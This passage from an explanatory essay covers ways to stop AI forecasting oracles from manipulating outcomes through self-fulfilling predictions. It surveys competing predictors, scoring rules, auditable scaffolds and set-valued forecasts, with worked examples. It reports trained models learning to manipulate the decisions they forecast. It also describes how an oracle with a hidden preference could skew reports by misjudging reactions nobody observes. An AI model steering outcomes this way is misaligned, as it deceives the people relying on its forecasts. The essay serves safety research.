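where q is the true chance after the chosen action. Each predictor's penalty also contained q(1 − q), the cost of unpredictability, but the subtraction removes it. A more predictable action helps both predictors equally, so neither gains by steering the decision-maker towards it.

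The decision-maker also needs a rule for combining the forecasts. In Hudson's main version, the rule is to take the most favourable forecast for each action and pick the action that looks best. Suppose both predictors claim that the better action in Othman and Sandholm's example has a 20% chance of success. If one switches to the true 50%, the decision-maker takes that action, and the honest predictor beats its rival by 0.3², or 0.09. Overstating the worse action's chance of success fails too, because if both predictors claim it is 60%, either can report the true 25% without changing the decision and beat the other by about 0.12.

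Hudson proves that this holds generally if all the predictors know the true chances. Whenever no predictor could do better by changing only its own report, the decision-maker takes the action she would have chosen if she had known those chances herself, and every forecast for that action is honest. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition can produce that result. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

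To test the method, Hudson trained models in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let the training gradients pass through the forecast's effect on the decision. Without competition, the models became very accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took, but their accuracy over all actions rose briefly and then dropped sharply. The decision-maker's results stopped improving at about the same time. With competition, accuracy and results both kept improving. In another experiment, competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model removed manipulation that the model had already learned, and did so faster and more thoroughly than blocking the gradients. We don't know whether this would hold for a large model with real decisions to influence.

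Forecasts for actions that nobody takes are less reliable, because predictors gain little by getting them right. The decision-maker can improve them by sometimes taking another action at random, and she can limit this to actions she would be willing to take, as Hudson shows. Alternatively, she can make every forecast honest by always picking an action on which the predictors disagree. However, if their forecasts differ even slightly by chance, she will then be picking actions regardless of what she wants.

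The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a diner asks which restaurant she would enjoy but not which dish. A predictor could then steer her towards a cheap dish by forecasting that she won't enjoy her meal. Longer lists reduce this influence. She can search one quickly by repeatedly halving it and asking which half contains the better option, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand actions.

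*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* offers two remedies that need only one predictor. One is to reward it mainly for how well the decision turns out and a little for accuracy. In the example with the 50% and 25% actions, suppose it gets 1 point for a success, plus 0.2 × (1 − its squared-error penalty). Honesty then earns 0.65 points on average and the lie about 0.41. This elicits the honest forecast by rewarding success, which gives the predictor the sort of preference that people worried about in oracles. The predictor's makers must also be able to specify what counts as a good result.

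The other remedy is to penalise only the forecast's error, as in the test with the concerts. With the squared penalty, two cases for each action are enough to estimate that error correctly on average. But every self-consistent forecast then has an expected penalty of zero. If the founder asks for a single number, 10%, 80% and 90% all tie, so another rule is still needed to choose among them.

Conditional forecasts leave the choice to the people who act. This works well for a hospital, which can decide on its own whether to provide extra care. It works less well for a crowd, because no single member can decide what everyone does. For example, a depositor who reads that the bank will survive if everyone stays calm still doesn't know whether everyone will.

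### Written rules for a separate program

In Bengio and colleagues' design, the predictor still forecasts what will happen after people read its answer, and it treats releasing a forecast as an intervention. For each number q, it estimates the chance of the event if someone released q. Each q has only one correct estimate, so the predictor never has to choose among self-consistent forecasts.

A separate program, called the scaffold, makes the choice. It looks for a self-consistent forecast. If there are several, it picks one by explicit criteria that auditors can inspect. If there are none, it can release a number that is as close to self-consistent as possible, or release nothing. According to Heitzig, the suggested criteria include calibration measures, the size of any remaining mismatch, and a preference for the forecast with the lower predicted probability of harm.

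These criteria can conflict. Suppose the scaffold at the dam could release only the two plain statements. A scaffold that minimised the mismatch would reassure the engineers, and the dam would fail 80% of the time, whereas one that minimised harm would warn them and reduce the failure rate to 10%. The safeguard that withholds dangerous forecasts would help only partly. Reassurance raises the log-odds of failure by about 0.54 compared with silence, so a strict enough limit would block it, but the dam would still fail 70% of the time if the scaffold stayed silent.

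The harm criterion amounts to a preference over futures if the founder's failure counts as a harm. The scaffold then works like the oracle that picked her best chance of success, which had a preference by both the working definition and the adaptation test. Bengio and colleagues accept this kind of agency as long as it is in code that people can read. They want to keep it out of the predictor, where people might not notice it.

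This improves on a hidden preference, since auditors can object to a written rule before anyone uses it. But the rule has to define harm, and the definition may determine which forecast is announced. Suppose, with invented figures, that investors put £10,000 into the founder's company after a 10% forecast and £1 million after a 90% forecast, and lose it all if she fails. The scaffold announces 90% if harm means the failure of the company, but 10% if harm means money lost, because the expected loss is £9,000 after a 10% forecast and £100,000 after a 90% forecast. The estimates of harm also come from the predictor, so if it misjudges the effects of its forecasts, even a well-written scaffold can choose the wrong one.

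### A range instead of a number

Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule that doesn't refer to any outcome. It is hard to define when such a set is self-consistent. Let f(C) be the chance of the event after the oracle announces the set C. Requiring only that f(C) belong to C is too weak. In the founder's case, the set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% both meet this requirement. They don't overlap, so there is no single smallest set to report. The range from 0% to 100% also always qualifies, although the founder learns nothing from it.

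Heitzig therefore considers what readers may do with the answer. Someone who reads that her chance lies between 10% and 40% may settle on a narrower range inside it and act on that. For each set C, his operator F collects the results of every such narrowing:

F(C) = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

A set of chances C is strongly self-consistent if F(C) = C. This means that announcing any subset of C leads to a chance in C, and that every chance in C can arise this way. The empty set is a subset of every C, and Heitzig treats announcing it as giving no forecast, so every strongly self-consistent set contains the no-report baseline.

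A smallest answer of this kind always exists, by a theorem of Knaster and Tarski. The proof uses only the fact that enlarging C never removes anything from F(C), which holds because a larger set has more subsets. A set C is closed off if F(C) lies inside C. At least one closed-off set exists, since the full range from 0% to 100% is closed off. Let L be the part that all closed-off sets share. Since L lies inside each of them, F(L) does too, so F(L) lies inside L. Applying F again shows that F(L) is closed off, so it contains L. Hence F(L) = L. L is the smallest such set because any set C with F(C) = C is closed off and therefore contains L.

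We can often find this answer by starting from the empty set and applying F repeatedly. The first step gives the baseline, the next adds the result of announcing the baseline, and so on. If the forecast has no effect, the process stops at once with a single number. The same happens with the first concert, because announcing its baseline of 40% leaves the chance at 40%.

Heitzig proves a simpler result for answers that must be unbroken intervals. It holds if announcing a higher single number never lowers the chance of the event, and small changes in the number have small effects. Announcing an interval must also never lead to a chance outside the range that the single numbers in it would produce. Under these conditions, the smallest self-consistent interval runs from the no-report baseline to the forecast that would be reached by repeatedly revising from that baseline. For the coin with a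 70% chance of heads before any forecast and a self-consistent forecast of 75%, the oracle would report 70% to 75%.

For the founder, Heitzig had to specify how people react to a range. He supposed that they respond to its midpoint, but that a wide range unsettles them and pulls the result towards 40%. If m is the midpoint, w the width and g the response to a single number, then

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w)g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

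This violates the condition on intervals near the top of the range. Announcing 98% to 100% gives her a chance of about 94.1%, but announcing any single number in that interval would give her at least 94.5%.

Without the restriction to intervals, the smallest self-consistent answer contains everything from 10% to about 26%, followed by scattered points such as 27%, 31% and 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90% because revisions that start from the baseline never reach them. Requiring an interval fills the gaps and gives 10% to 40%, even though the theorem's conditions don't fully hold here. Heitzig's even-handed version starts from the baseline and all three self-consistent numbers, and gives 10% to 90%.

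A founder deciding whether to go on can do little with "10% to 90%". She does learn from it that her prospects depend heavily on what people believe, which a single forecast of 10% would have hidden. But the method can lose information even when there was no choice to remove, as on the road agency's bridge, where only a forecast of 50% was self-consistent. If drivers respond to the midpoint of a range, the smallest interval is 38% to 70%, because it has to include the baseline of 70% and the result of announcing it. The agency would help drivers more by announcing 50%.

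The designer still has to choose between the smallest answer and the even-handed one, which Heitzig calls "a real modelling decision". We can use his formula to work out how this choice affects the founder and compare the result with those of the other methods.

| What the founder and her investors read | Her chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| 40%, the counterfactual forecast | 31% |
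| 90%, the self-consistent forecast with the lowest risk of failure | 90% |
| 10% to 40%, the smallest interval | 22% |
| 10% to 90%, the even-handed range | 41% |

The even-handed range leaves the founder's chance of success almost what it would have been without a forecast, while the smallest interval nearly halves it. Neither rule refers to success or failure, and a designer who fixes one of them for all future questions can't easily use it to target a particular founder. The forecast's readers also make part of the choice. If they all settle on 90%, or all settle on 10%, that forecast comes true. This isn't guaranteed if the investors settle on one number and the founder on another.

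Heitzig leaves open how the oracle should estimate f for answers it never gives. People can observe the result only for the announced set, but the calculation depends on the predicted results of many others. So an oracle with a hidden preference could still shift the reported range by misjudging reactions that nobody will observe, much as Othman and Sandholm's expert could lie about the action that nobody took. Training that never rewards influence would give the oracle no reason to do this, so a set-valued answer still depends on how the designers trained the predictor.
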